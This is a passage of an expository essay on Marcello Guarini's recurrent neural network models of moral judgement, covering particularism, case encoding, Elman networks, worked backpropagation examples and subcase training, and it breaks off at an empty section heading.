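# Neural network models of moral judgement and how they handle cases with several motives or consequences

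## Can moral judgement be learned from cases without rules?

A neural network model of moral judgement is a computer program that takes a description of an action, such as "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", and classifies it as permissible or impermissible. It learns to do this from example cases that a person has already judged, and nobody writes moral rules into it. Most of the work on small models of this kind comes from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and was published between 2005 and 2016. He wanted to test the claim in moral philosophy that someone could learn the difference between right and wrong from cases, without moral rules.

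The claim is easier to believe for simple cases than for those where an action has several motives or consequences, some counting in its favour and others against it.

### Networks and connectionism

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a number of its own, its weight. To work out the activation of a unit $j$, the program takes every unit $i$ that feeds into it, multiplies that unit's activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function $f$ that usually keeps the result within bounds:

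$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\right)$$

Here $b_j$ is a constant specific to unit $j$. Input units represent the description of a case, and an output unit represents the verdict. Hidden units usually lie between them, and their joint activity is the network's internal representation of the case.

The weights typically start out random, so the first verdicts are worthless. During training, the program runs a case through the network, compares the output with the trainer's verdict on that case, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole set of examples, often thousands of times. Whatever the network has learned by the end is stored in its weights, and the program contains no written rule such as "killing is wrong".

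Suppose a network has only two inputs, one for killing and one for self-defence, connected directly to the output with weights of −2 and +3. If we read a negative output as impermissible and a positive one as permissible, a killing on its own is impermissible, at −2, but a killing in self-defence is permissible, at −2 + 3 = +1.

Connectionism is the view that minds work roughly like neural networks, so that thinking transforms patterns of activation through weighted connections and learning gradually changes the weights. The rival view is that the mind stores something like sentences and applies rules to them step by step. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland explains connectionist representation using the eye. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and the pattern of activity across all of them at once represents the scene in front of you.

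### Two readings of "killing is wrong"

Whether anyone can learn morality without rules depends on what counts as a rule. Guarini uses a distinction that the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge helped to set out.

A total standard is a moral rule without exceptions, so the verdict on a case can be deduced from the rule and the facts. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jill killed Jack, then Jill did something wrong. No further information can change that conclusion, not even that Jack was trying to kill her.

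A contributory standard, also called a *pro tanto* standard, fixes only which way a feature counts. On this reading, "killing is wrong" means that the killing counts against Jill's action. Her acting in self-defence counts in favour of it, and if the self-defence outweighs the killing, the action is permissible overall. Some philosophers hold that a contributory standard also fixes how much a feature counts. Guarini adopts a weaker version, in which the amount can vary between cases but the direction cannot. The two-input network above follows contributory standards of the stricter kind, because its −2 and +3 never change.

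A defender of total standards can amend the rule to "killing is wrong except in self-defence", but that exception needs its own exception for someone who meets a shove with a gunshot. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who opposes moral principles of every kind, makes a more basic objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Suppose one total standard condemns every lie and another approves every act that saves a life. A single lie that saves a life then refutes one of them. Total standards therefore can't allow for real reasons on both sides of a case, and Dancy thinks such conflict is too central to moral life for a theory to leave out. Contributory standards allow for it but don't supply a method for weighing the conflicting reasons.

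### Particularism, generalism and holism

Generalists think that moral judgement depends on principles, and particularists deny it. Each name covers several positions, many of which McKeever and Ridge distinguish in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Some particularists hold that there are no moral principles at all. Others hold only that we lack good reason to believe in any, or that people do better not to be guided by them. In the version Dancy considers most defensible, some principles may be true, but moral thought would be perfectly rational without them.

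The main argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the view that whether and how a feature counts as a reason depends on the other features of the case. Dancy's favourite illustrations are non-moral. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Its appearance then gives you no reason to believe it is red, not even an outweighed one.

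The opposing view, atomism, holds that a feature which counts against an action in one case counts against it in every case. The standard example is lying during a bluffing game, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives both sides. A holist thinks the lie doesn't count against bluffing and may even count in its favour, since it makes the game more fun. An atomist can reply that the lie still counts against bluffing but that the harmless pleasure outweighs it. Both reach the same verdict, so the dispute is hard to settle by looking at verdicts one at a time.

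A little arithmetic shows what the dispute means for a network. Let $L$ be 1 if the action involves lying and 0 if not, and let $G$ be 1 if the people involved are playing a bluffing game. A network without hidden units can only add:

$$S = b + w_L L + w_G G$$

Adding a lie changes this score by $w_L$ whether or not it is told in a game, so the network is atomist by construction. A hidden unit that switches on only when both features are present, connected to the output with weight $v$, changes the effect of the lie to $w_L + vG$. With $w_L = -2$ and $v = 3$, lying lowers the score by two points in ordinary life and raises it by one in a card game. A network with hidden units can therefore represent reasons that behave as the holist expects. Training may not produce such a network, however, and Guarini argues that contributory standards describe the trained one better.

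Holism doesn't settle the argument over principles either, since how context changes a reason might itself follow a rule. The formula $w_L + vG$ is one such rule. McKeever and Ridge read Kant as holding that the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents".

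### How could a particularist learn anything?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith put the question that brought neural networks into this debate, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their argument, in the version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, runs roughly as follows:

1. Two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. So every right action has a non-moral description that guarantees its rightness, and a list of all these descriptions, perhaps an endless one, would cover all the right actions.
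3. People are competent with the word "right". They learn it from a limited number of examples and go on to apply it to new cases.
4. They could not do this unless the descriptions on the list had something in common for a learner to pick up.
5. A true statement that connects this common element with rightness is a moral principle.

If all of this holds, there are moral principles and particularism is false. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012), Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept that the common element can be an enormously complex either-or pattern, in which every right action has at least one feature from some set but no single feature is shared by all of them. They cannot believe that people would sort actions so consistently if there were no pattern at all.

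In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy considers three objections about rationality and ranks the one about learning from experience as the hardest. An adolescent might see no point in tact until one occasion makes its importance plain, and then be tactful on other occasions from then on. A generalist can easily explain this by saying that the adolescent extracted a principle. Dancy suggests instead that experience teaches people what to look out for and what sort of difference a feature can make, which informs their next judgement without dictating it.

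Dancy (1999) replied directly to the challenge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, which is dated a year before the chapter by Jackson, Pettit and Smith appeared in print. The paper disputes the fourth premise. Dancy grants that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must therefore resemble one another in ways only a generalist can accept. Part of his case rests on the work on prototypes by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. She found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. The concept "right" may work in the same way. Guarini reports that Dancy also suggests artificial neural networks might show how such learning could happen without moral rules.

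It remains open whether "right" is enough like "bird". Tsu defends the particularists here and adds Jay Garfield's point that a pattern finite people can learn ought to be fairly short and clear, yet nobody has stated one even for "game". That seems to me a better objection to short patterns than to patterns in general, because people can follow regularities they cannot state, as they do with grammar.

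A trained network that gave the intended verdicts on new cases would be a counterexample to the view that a learner needs moral rules to start from. As Guarini points out, the program does follow rules, such as the equation for activations and the procedure for adjusting weights, but neither is about morality. The same equation and procedure would work equally well for training a network to sort fruit.

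A network that learned to judge cases without being given rules would not show that the cases lack a pattern. Once training ends, the network's weights are fixed, and one could write out the complete formula that leads from description to verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could call that formula the common element. Dancy could answer that a formula with hundreds of numbers in it is not what anybody means by a moral principle. He would have some support, since McKeever and Ridge report that both camps refuse to count as principles sprawling either-or generalisations that explain nothing. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), in which Guarini raises doubts about Dancy's suggestion, gives a central place to "surveyable" standards, meaning those of limited length and complexity. The question is then whether some short set of standards captures what the network does, and answering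 it requires examining how the network works internally as well as how it scores.

The trainer supplies the verdicts, and if the trainer reached them by applying a rule, the network may simply have recovered that rule. The trainer also decides which facts go into each description, so the network doesn't have to learn, as a child does, that a motive matters and the colour of someone's coat does not.

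### Churchland's case for moral skill

Since the late 1980s, Churchland has argued that trained networks learn to group similar cases together, and that brains do the same. On this view, moral knowledge is a skill that experience builds into the connections between neurons, much as training builds a network's verdicts into its weights.

*Rules* argues that moral judgement does not depend on rules, starting with evidence from animals. A rule in the literal sense needs a language to express it. Chimpanzees, wolves and lions have no language, yet they live in ordered groups whose young must learn what the others will tolerate. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant and return the food to the infant. Churchland also cites global aphasia, a condition in which a stroke destroys the ability to produce or understand language. His relative Aunt Betty had this condition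 and could no longer grasp any rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly.

Churchland also argues from expertise and speed that moral agents must be doing something other than following rules. Nobody becomes a good basketball player by memorising instructions, and a player who knew 10,000 of them could not find the relevant one in time. In chess, with about thirty legal moves per turn, looking four rounds ahead by brute force means evaluating almost a trillion sequences. A computer can win by following rules on that scale, but a brain cannot, because its cyclic processes run at no more than about a hundred per second. Human chess players must therefore be using some other method.

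These arguments are strong against the idea that people consult a list of verbal rules, but weaker against rules in general. Aunt Betty had used language for decades before her stroke, so her case bears on how people exercise moral judgement and much less on how they acquire it. The animal examples are relevant only if scolding a thief is a moral judgement, which many philosophers would dispute. A skill can also conform to principles that the skilled person never thinks about. McKeever and Ridge make this point against particularists who compare moral judgement to perception. Their example is a fluent speaker, who just sees that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar may be a system of rules.

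A trained network can show that Churchland's alternative is coherent by holding something that works like moral knowledge, at least within a small domain, without storing any sentences. Showing that human brains work this way would require evidence about people, such as whether they make the same mistakes as the network or find the same cases difficult.

### Compound and mixed cases

None of this means much if the network has only memorised its examples. A lookup table, a list of cases with a verdict next to each, would get every training case right without learning anything in the sense that interests Dancy or Churchland. The network must also generalise, which means giving the intended verdict on cases that were not in the training set.

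Some new cases are a harder test of this than others. A component is a motive or consequence in the description of a case. "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" has one component. "Jill kills Jack in self-defence, and many innocent people survive as a result" has two, which makes it a compound case. If many innocent people die as a result instead, the case is both compound and mixed, because one component counts for permissibility and the other counts against it.

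*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* gives an example. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because of the broken promise, and we return to our first judgement. Most people can follow this without having met that combination of facts before.

A lookup table can't learn moral judgement from cases, because it has no entry for a combination of components until somebody adds one. Fourteen components make 91 possible pairs and 364 possible triples. To judge a new combination, a learner must have learned something about the components from cases where they appeared separately that still applies when they appear together.

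In a compound case that is not mixed, every component supports the same judgement, so a learner can give the right answer by considering only one of them. This shortcut fails in a mixed case whenever the learner ignores the component that should decide the judgement.

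## How a moral case is turned into input for a recurrent network

Somebody has to turn a case such as "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" into numbers before a network can learn from it. Guarini's network, the Moral Case Classifier (MCC), takes in a case one phrase at a time. Whoever chooses the phrases settles several moral questions before training starts.

### The vocabulary

In Guarini (2013), *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, every case is written in the order agent, action, agent, any motives, any consequences. The agents are Jack and Jill, and the action is either killing or allowing to die. With six possible motives and eight possible consequences, the vocabulary has 18 phrases. Each phrase has its own vector, a fixed list of numbers.

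"Jill kills Jack to make money" has four phrases, and the intended verdict is impermissible. In a six-phrase case, Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved, so the intended verdict is permissible. "Allows to die" is a single phrase with a single vector, so the victim's name has to come after all of it, as in the odd-sounding "Jack allows to die Jill out of revenge". Other phrases cover freedom from an imposed burden, the relief of extreme suffering and the suffering of many innocents.

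Even this small vocabulary produces too many cases to judge by hand. Jack and Jill can swap roles and there are two actions, which makes four possible openings. Each of the fourteen motives and consequences can be present or absent, so there are 4 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 cases, even if we ignore their order.

Half of those cases differ from the other half only in who does what to whom, which shouldn't affect the verdict. But Jack and Jill have different vectors, so the network has to learn from examples that the names don't matter. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early version of Guarini's network with 22 training cases, most of which had a counterpart with the names swapped. If Jack killed Jill and innocent lives were saved, there was usually a case in which Jill killed Jack with the same result.

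The MCC has eight input units, so each vector contains eight numbers. Each phrase is represented by a different pattern across these units, because the simplest code, which sets a separate unit to 1 when a phrase is present and 0 otherwise, would need 18 units. The pattern for "kills" carries no information about death, so the network can learn the moral significance of killing only from the verdicts that come with it. Because the phrases share units, two with similar patterns affect an untrained network in similar ways, whatever they mean, and the network has to learn to distinguish them during training.

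Since the patterns have no built-in meaning, a pattern from outside the vocabulary can serve as a blank. Guarini put one in place of the action, giving "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", to see how the network treats the rest of the case without the killing. But the unfamiliar pattern still passes through the weights from the input units, so it can affect the hidden units.

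### Why the network needs a memory

The input units no longer hold "kills" when they receive "in self-defence", so if a network responded only to its current input, its output would reflect the motive but not the act. Such a network also could not distinguish "Jill kills Jack" from "Jack kills Jill", because both consist of the same three vectors.

Guarini uses a simple recurrent network, a design that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman developed for language. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) objects to the obvious alternative of laying the whole sequence out in a row of slots and processing it all at once. Something has to store the items until the sequence is complete, and it isn't clear how a system would detect that point. The number of slots also limits the length of the sequence. Elman's most serious objection is that the network would not naturally treat a pattern the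 same way when it appears in a different position. The patterns 011100000 and 000111000 look like the same pattern shifted two places, but they activate mostly different units. In the MCC's vocabulary, the saving of many innocent lives might be the fourth phrase of one case and the sixth of another. With a slot for each position, whatever the network had learned about the phrase in slot four would not carry over to slot six.

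A network without memory, called feedforward because activation runs only from input to output, avoids that problem if each slot belongs to a feature instead of a position. Guarini's vocabulary would need fifteen such slots, one for the action and fourteen for the motives and consequences, if we leave out the names. The network would receive the whole case at once, so early phrases couldn't fade and the order of phrases couldn't matter. But the builder has to fix the list of slots in advance. A new motive would need a new input unit, with new weights to every hidden unit, whereas in the MCC it would need only a new pattern over the existing eight units. The feedforward network also couldn't represent two separate rescues, or a motive of Jack's as well as one of Jill's. These are modest drawbacks for 18 phrases, and a feedforward network might well have worked. The advantage of the recurrent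 design is that a trainer can follow the verdict as the case unfolds and even correct it along the way.

### Elman's design

Elman added a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After each step, the program copies the activations of the hidden units into the context units. At the next step, the hidden units receive the new input together with their own previous activations. Training adjusts the weights from the context units back to the hidden units, but the copying connections keep a fixed weight of 1.0.

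If $x(t)$ is the vector for the phrase at step $t$, and $h(t)$ is the list of hidden activations after that phrase, then

$$h(t) = f\big(W x(t) + U h(t-1) + b\big)$$

$$y(t) = g\big(v \cdot h(t) + c\big)$$

The table of weights $W$ sets how the new phrase affects the hidden units, and $U$ sets how the previous state affects them. The weights in $v$ turn the hidden activations into the output $y(t)$. Guarini's target for this output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. As before, $b$ and $c$ are constants, and $f$ and $g$ keep activations within bounds. $W$, $U$ and $v$ are the same at every step, so a case with six phrases needs no more weights than a case with four.

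The computer scientist Michael Jordan had proposed a similar network in 1986, but it fed back the output instead of the hidden activations. This would work poorly for moral cases because the MCC has a single output unit, and a copy of its output would preserve only how permissible the case looked so far, without the reasons.

The MCC has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit, for a total of 57. Guarini doesn't suggest that a network of this size is biologically plausible. He chose 24 hidden units because he could not get the network to train reliably with fewer.

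The network has 792 adjustable weights, not counting 25 constants. There are 8 × 24 = 192 weights from the input units to the hidden units, 24 × 24 = 576 from the context units to the hidden units, and 24 from the hidden units to the output.

The figure of 576 assumes that every context unit feeds every hidden unit, as in Elman's networks. Guarini describes the context units as connected one-to-one with the hidden units. This fits the copying step, but it could also mean that each context unit feeds back only to its own partner, which would require 24 weights instead of 576. Elman's wiring is more likely, because Guarini calls the MCC a simple recurrent network and cites Elman in both works he refers readers to for details, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* and the book chapter *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011).

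### What the context units preserve

Elman's first demonstration used only two hidden units. The input was a stream of 3,000 ones and zeros in groups of three. The first two digits of each group were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The network had to predict the next digit at every point. Only the third was predictable, and predicting it required both digits before it, the first of which was no longer in the input. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error dropped at every third digit, so the context units must have been supplying that first digit.

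A larger experiment by Elman is closer to Guarini's problem. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 words, and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. Each word was represented by a vector with a single 1 in it, which contained no information about the word's meaning or part of speech. After six passes through the sentences, Elman examined the hidden activations and found that they separated nouns from verbs and, within the nouns, animate things from inanimate ones. The network could learn these distinctions only from word order, which the psychologist Jay McClelland compared to learning a language from the radio.

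The hidden activations for a single word also varied with what came before it. Activations for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly clustered, as did those for "boy" at the end. The same mechanism lets the MCC use one vector for Jack whether he is the killer or the victim. When "Jack" comes after "Jill kills", the context units are in a different state than when "Jack" comes first, so the hidden units can end up in a different state too.

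The context units hold only what was in the hidden units one step earlier, which was itself a blend of a new phrase and an older state, so they don't keep a full record of the case. Elman stresses that training shapes this memory to suit the task. In the MCC, details that don't affect the verdict, such as names, can fade without increasing the error. Each new phrase transforms the old state again, so relevant details can fade too, which is a danger in long cases.

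### A case worked by hand

A toy network with two hidden units shows how the equations work. Its weights are invented, not taken from the MCC. Both $f$ and $g$ are the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the constants are zero. Each hidden unit receives 1.5 times its own previous activation. The output weights are −2 and 3, the same as in the two-input network that combined killing and self-defence by simple addition.

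Each phrase adds a fixed amount to the input of each hidden unit, which is the term $Wx(t)$ in the equation. The names add nothing to either unit, "kills" adds 1.5 to the first, and "in self-defence" adds 2 to the second. Both units start at zero.

| Phrase | Push on unit 1 | Push on unit 2 | Unit 1 afterwards | Unit 2 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 1.5 | 0 | 0.905 | 0 | −0.948 |
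| Jack | 0 | 0 | 0.876 | 0 | −0.942 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 2 | 0.865 | 0.964 | 0.822 |

After three phrases the hidden state is (0.876, 0), and the output is firmly on the impermissible side. When "in self-defence" arrives, the first unit becomes tanh(1.5 × 0.876) = 0.865. It still represents the killing, only slightly more weakly, although that phrase was the input two steps earlier. The second unit becomes tanh(2) = 0.964. The output is then tanh(−2 × 0.865 + 3 × 0.964) = tanh(1.162) = 0.822, which is permissible.

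If the fourth phrase is "to make money" and it pushes the second unit by −1, the final output is −0.999. The state before the fourth phrase is identical in both cases, so the difference in output comes only from the motive.

So far this toy network does little more than add up reasons with a delay. We can add a cross-connection, so that the second hidden unit also receives −1 times the previous activation of the first. The memory of the killing then lowers the second unit's activation, which is −0.719 after "Jill kills Jack" and rises only to 0.046 after "in self-defence". The output ends at −0.921, so the killing remains impermissible, even though "in self-defence" pushes the unit up as much as before.

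The self-defence still counts in Jill's favour in this second version, but not enough to outweigh the killing. It raises the score (the sum before the final tanh) by about 2.3, compared with about 2.9 in the first version. Guarini's weaker kind of contributory standard allows the amount of a contribution to change in this way while its direction stays the same.

### What the encoding settles in advance

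Each phrase is an indivisible symbol. The saving of many innocent lives and the suffering of many innocents both concern the innocent, but the coding scheme doesn't mark this connection. Freedom from an imposed burden appears in the vocabulary twice, as a motive and as a consequence, with a separate vector for each, so any link between wanting that freedom and getting it has to come from training. A phrase outside the vocabulary, such as the saving of one innocent life, has no meaning for the network, even though someone who understands the other phrases would easily understand it.

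The vocabulary also cannot express degree. Someone who answers a shove with a gunshot would be described as acting "in self-defence", just like someone fighting off a murderer. In one of Guarini's own examples, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave. Depending on the version, the people inside can escape by killing him, wounding him gravely or asking him to exert himself a little. The moral differences between these versions matter to Guarini's argument about similarity, but the MCC could represent only the first, because its only actions are killing and allowing to die. It also could not represent the example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* of a broken promise that costs lives.

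Guarini acknowledges that he has "simply given the MCC the features it is expected to use", and he thinks inferring unstated features would take resources beyond this one network. He also points out that people often see or hear what is happening instead of reading a description of it.

Guarini's treatment of abortion shows how much the choice of features can matter. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson, you wake up in hospital connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Music lovers have kidnapped you because he needs your kidneys to survive. Thomson compares this with pregnancy after rape. The MCC's vocabulary reduces the violinist case to one person allowing another to die, with freedom from an imposed burden as the result. This leaves out the kidnapping and the violinist's blamelessness, although Guarini suggests in *Particularism, Analogy, and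 Moral Cognition* that a victim's blamelessness may make killing worse.

In the longer version, for a difficult pregnancy, Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. "Jack" is the fetus and has the same vector as an adult called Jack would have, so the input doesn't distinguish between them. This is a fair way to represent Thomson's comparison, since she grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person, but many people would reject the description before hearing any verdict on it. The modeller also has to choose between the vectors for "kills" and "allows to die", which is contentious because some philosophers think this distinction is the crucial difference between the two cases.

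The input also omits probability. The network treats every listed consequence as having happened, and there is no way to record that Jill thought it likely or that she took a reckless gamble which paid off. If a case includes the motive "to defend the innocent" but no consequence, the network also receives the same input whether the innocent died anyway or the description stopped early.

The input also has no separate way to represent how an action, a motive and a result are related. If Jill kills Jack and many innocent lives are saved, Jack's death may have been the means of saving them or a side effect of the rescue. Many people think this difference matters morally, but both versions consist of the same phrases in the same order. Guarini accepts that the MCC does not handle relations between relations, such as the one in "she killed him *because* it would save them". He sees no obvious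 reason why a simple recurrent network could not learn to handle them. He may be right, but more training on the present 18 phrases would not be enough, because cases that differ only in how their parts are related would still give the network identical input.

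## How the network is trained to give verdicts

For each training example, Guarini had to supply both a description in phrases and the verdict the network should learn to give.

### Who decides what is correct

Each training case comes with one of the two targets, 1 or −1. Guarini designed some of these cases to reflect the views of people who think you may disconnect yourself from Thomson's violinist but who oppose abortion after rape. In four of the 59 training cases for his 2013 network, someone kills and gains freedom from an imposed burden, and he labels all four impermissible. In another four, someone allows a person to die and gains the same freedom, and he labels all four permissible. Guarini takes no position on abortion here. He chose these verdicts to study how someone who holds them might still see the two kinds of case as similar.

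In every result for the MCC, "correct" therefore means that the output matches the verdict the modeller chose. A modeller who accepted Thomson's argument could change four targets from −1 to 1, and the same program would train the network towards the opposite verdicts on those cases. The modeller also chooses the verdicts for the test cases. A high test score would show that the network had learned one set of opinions well enough to apply them to new cases, which is what Guarini needs for the debate about learning. It would not be evidence that the opinions are right or that many people share them.

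The targets are also coarse. A target of 1 covers both an action that is barely acceptable and one that is morally required. An output of 0.3 probably means that training has left the case unresolved, not that the action is slightly permissible, because no complete case has a target between −1 and 1.

A network can also learn something the trainer did not intend. Wallach reports that Guarini's early network could develop a bias for or against one sex if the cases about Jack and the cases about Jill did not match exactly. This can happen because each target applies to a whole description and doesn't indicate which phrase is responsible for it. If Jill committed most of the impermissible killings in the training set, her name would help to predict −1, and training would adjust the weights accordingly.

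### How an error changes the weights

In his 2013 account of the MCC, Guarini refers to the learning procedure only as "the training algorithm". The standard choice for a simple recurrent network, and the one Elman used, is backpropagation. It starts from a measure of how wrong the output is. If $d(t)$ is the target after phrase $t$ and $y(t)$ is the output, the usual measure for a case is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(d(t) - y(t)\big)^2$$

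Squaring makes errors in both directions count, and makes large errors count for much more than small ones. The program then works out, for each weight $w$, how $E$ would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves the weight the other way:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is named for the order of the calculation, which starts with the error at the output and works back through the hidden units to the input.

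The toy network with a cross-connection needs some training. After "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" its output is −0.921, and the target is 1. One of the weights responsible runs from the phrase "in self-defence" to the second hidden unit, and its value is 2. If we treat the phrase as a single input that is set to 1, and look only at the error after the last phrase, the calculation for this weight is

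$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = -(d-y)\,(1-y^2)\,v_2\,(1-h_2^2)$$

The first factor is the error, 1 − (−0.9206) = 1.9206. The second, 1 − 0.9206² = 0.1525, is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the score. The third is the weight of 3 from the second hidden unit to the output. The fourth, 0.9979, is how strongly that hidden unit responds to a small change in its input, and it is close to 1 because the unit's activation is only 0.046. Their product, with the minus sign, is −0.877. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.088, from 2 to 2.088.

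If the program changes nothing else and runs the case again, the output moves from −0.921 to −0.870. The verdict on Jill's self-defence is still "impermissible", but by a slightly smaller margin.

In practice, the program adjusts all the weights together. The output weight on the first hidden unit, which records the killing, goes from −2 to −1.975. This moves the output for Jill's case closer to its target, but it also makes killing count slightly less in every other case, including those where somebody kills for money. If the outputs for those cases drift too far from −1, the program uses the errors to move the weight back. Training therefore takes many passes through the whole set, in small steps, to find weights that suit all the cases.

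The factor $1 - y^2$ is close to zero when the output is close to 1 or −1, so a network learns slowly when its output is near the wrong extreme. If the toy network's output had been −0.999, the weight change would have been about seventy times smaller, other things being equal. An output unit of this type never quite reaches 1 or −1, so the trainer has to choose how close the output must get before training stops.

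### Straight training and subcase training

Guarini tried two ways of handling the outputs that the network produces before it has received the whole case. In straight training, the target for these outputs is 0. In subcase training, the network learns to classify the case while it is still coming in.

Guarini's six-phrase example of a permissible killing would go like this:

| Phrase just received | Target in straight training | Target in subcase training |
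|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 0 | −1 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| to defend the innocent | 0 | 1 |
| many innocent lives are saved | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column is a reconstruction from Guarini's description of the method. The two zeros are the natural choice because there is no complete action to judge until the network receives the victim's name. The −1 needs more justification because it affects how we should interpret one of his results.

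Straight training gives the network one verdict for this case, while subcase training gives it four, one of which reverses the verdict before it. A person who hears that someone broke a promise, and then that breaking it saved a life, reverses their judgement in the same way. Subcase training teaches such reversals directly, whereas in straight training the network has to infer from complete cases how a new fact changes a verdict.

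Guarini compared the two methods in his research for *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* and *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*. In a later summary, he calls subcase training "vastly superior". It was faster whenever both methods worked, and it also trained some networks that straight training could not. He used it for all the 2013 simulations.

That summary gives no training times and no count of failed runs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. "Could not train" also applies only to the runs that somebody tried. Whether a network trains can depend on its random starting weights and learning rate, so some of the failed networks might have trained with different settings. Still, a method that does better in every comparison probably has a real advantage.

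A drawback of subcase training is that the trainer must supply more verdicts. A child who hears a story about a fight doesn't usually get a ruling after every clause, so a network that needs these rulings is a weaker model of learning from whole cases. Subcase training may also build in the orderly structure that Guarini later finds inside the network.

### Why earlier verdicts help

One likely reason is that the procedure Elman used does not carry the error back through earlier steps. The error after a phrase adjusts the weights from that phrase and from the context units. The network can therefore learn to use an earlier phrase only if the context units still hold some trace of it when an informative target arrives. Backpropagation through time does carry the error back, but it takes more computation.

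Suppose a hidden unit in an untrained network responds to "kills" and keeps 30% of its activation from each step to the next. When "Jack" arrives, the context units hold the full response to "kills". By the sixth phrase, they hold 0.3³ of it, or about 3%. Backpropagation multiplies the change in a context weight by the activation of the context unit, so the correction at the end of the case is about 1/37 as large as it would have been after "Jack". With straight training, this weak correction is the only one that concerns the verdict, because the earlier targets are all zero and train the network to output zero in response to "kills".

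The same goes for motives. "In self-defence" is the fourth of six phrases. With subcase training, the network receives the target for this phrase while it is still on the input units. With straight training, the target at that point is 0, and the verdict comes two phrases later.

Straight training may have a second problem, which has nothing to do with memory. The MCC's vocabulary has no phrase that marks the end of a case. Suppose that the training set contains "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" as a complete case and also contains the six-phrase case above. After four phrases, the network has received exactly the same input in both, but the target is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. No set of weights can satisfy both. If $n$ longer cases begin with the same four phrases, the output with the smallest total error is

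$$y = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

If a case is also the beginning of one longer case, the best output is 0.5, and if it begins three, the best output is 0.25. The sign is still right, but the error can never get close to zero, so a trainer who waits for that will conclude that the network is untrainable. How much this affected Guarini's networks depends on how many of his cases were the beginnings of other cases. Subcase training avoids the conflict because the target depends only on the phrases read so far.

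The timing explanation predicts that straight training should do worst on long cases. The conflict explanation predicts that straight training should do badly even on short cases if many of them are the beginnings of other cases, and that adding an end marker should help. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations fairly easily.

### Was the network trained on "Jill kills Jack"?

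Guarini's trained network classifies the bare cases "Jill kills Jack" and "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. He remarks that the network was "never directly trained" on such cases, which makes the result sound like generalisation. On that reading, the network would have learned what killing alone contributes to the verdict from cases where killing always came with a motive or a consequence.

As Guarini notes, every training case has at least one motive or consequence, and only some of the test cases have neither. But every case in which Jill is the killer begins with "Jill kills Jack", and in subcase training the network has some target after those words. If that target was −1, the network had already been trained many times on "Jill kills Jack" alone, with the same verdict it later gave. Each opening would come up about fifteen times in every pass if Guarini spread the four possible openings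 evenly across the 59 training cases.

The test result is good evidence that the target was −1. With no end marker, the bare case and the opening of a longer case are the same input, so the network must give the same output for both if its context units start from the same state each time. A network trained towards 0 at that point would give an output near 0 for the bare case, which is no verdict, but the MCC's output was "impermissible". A target of −1 is the simpler explanation and the natural reading of "classifying the case as it comes in", although the target could have been 0 if the network fitted it badly and Guarini counted a slightly negative output as a verdict.

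So "never directly trained" is true of complete cases, but it should carry little weight as evidence of generalisation, because the network was probably trained to give its verdict on a bare killing. This is less of a problem for Guarini, who uses the result to rule out the idea that killing generally counts towards permissibility in this network. That argument depends much more on how the trained network behaves than on how it came to behave that way.

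His test with a blank in place of the action is better evidence of generalisation. When the result is freedom from an imposed burden, the network outputs "permissible". It could not have learned that answer from a subcase, because its training never included the blank.

Subcase training also requires the modeller to give verdicts on the openings of cases that people might prefer not to judge. Most people will accept −1 for "Jill kills Jack" until they learn more. "Jill allows to die Jack" is harder because we don't know whether she could have saved him or what that would have involved, and a sensible person might decline to answer. If the modeller enters 1 or −1 anyway, the network learns a presumption about allowing people to die, even if no complete case in the training set contains it.

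### Should simple cases come first?

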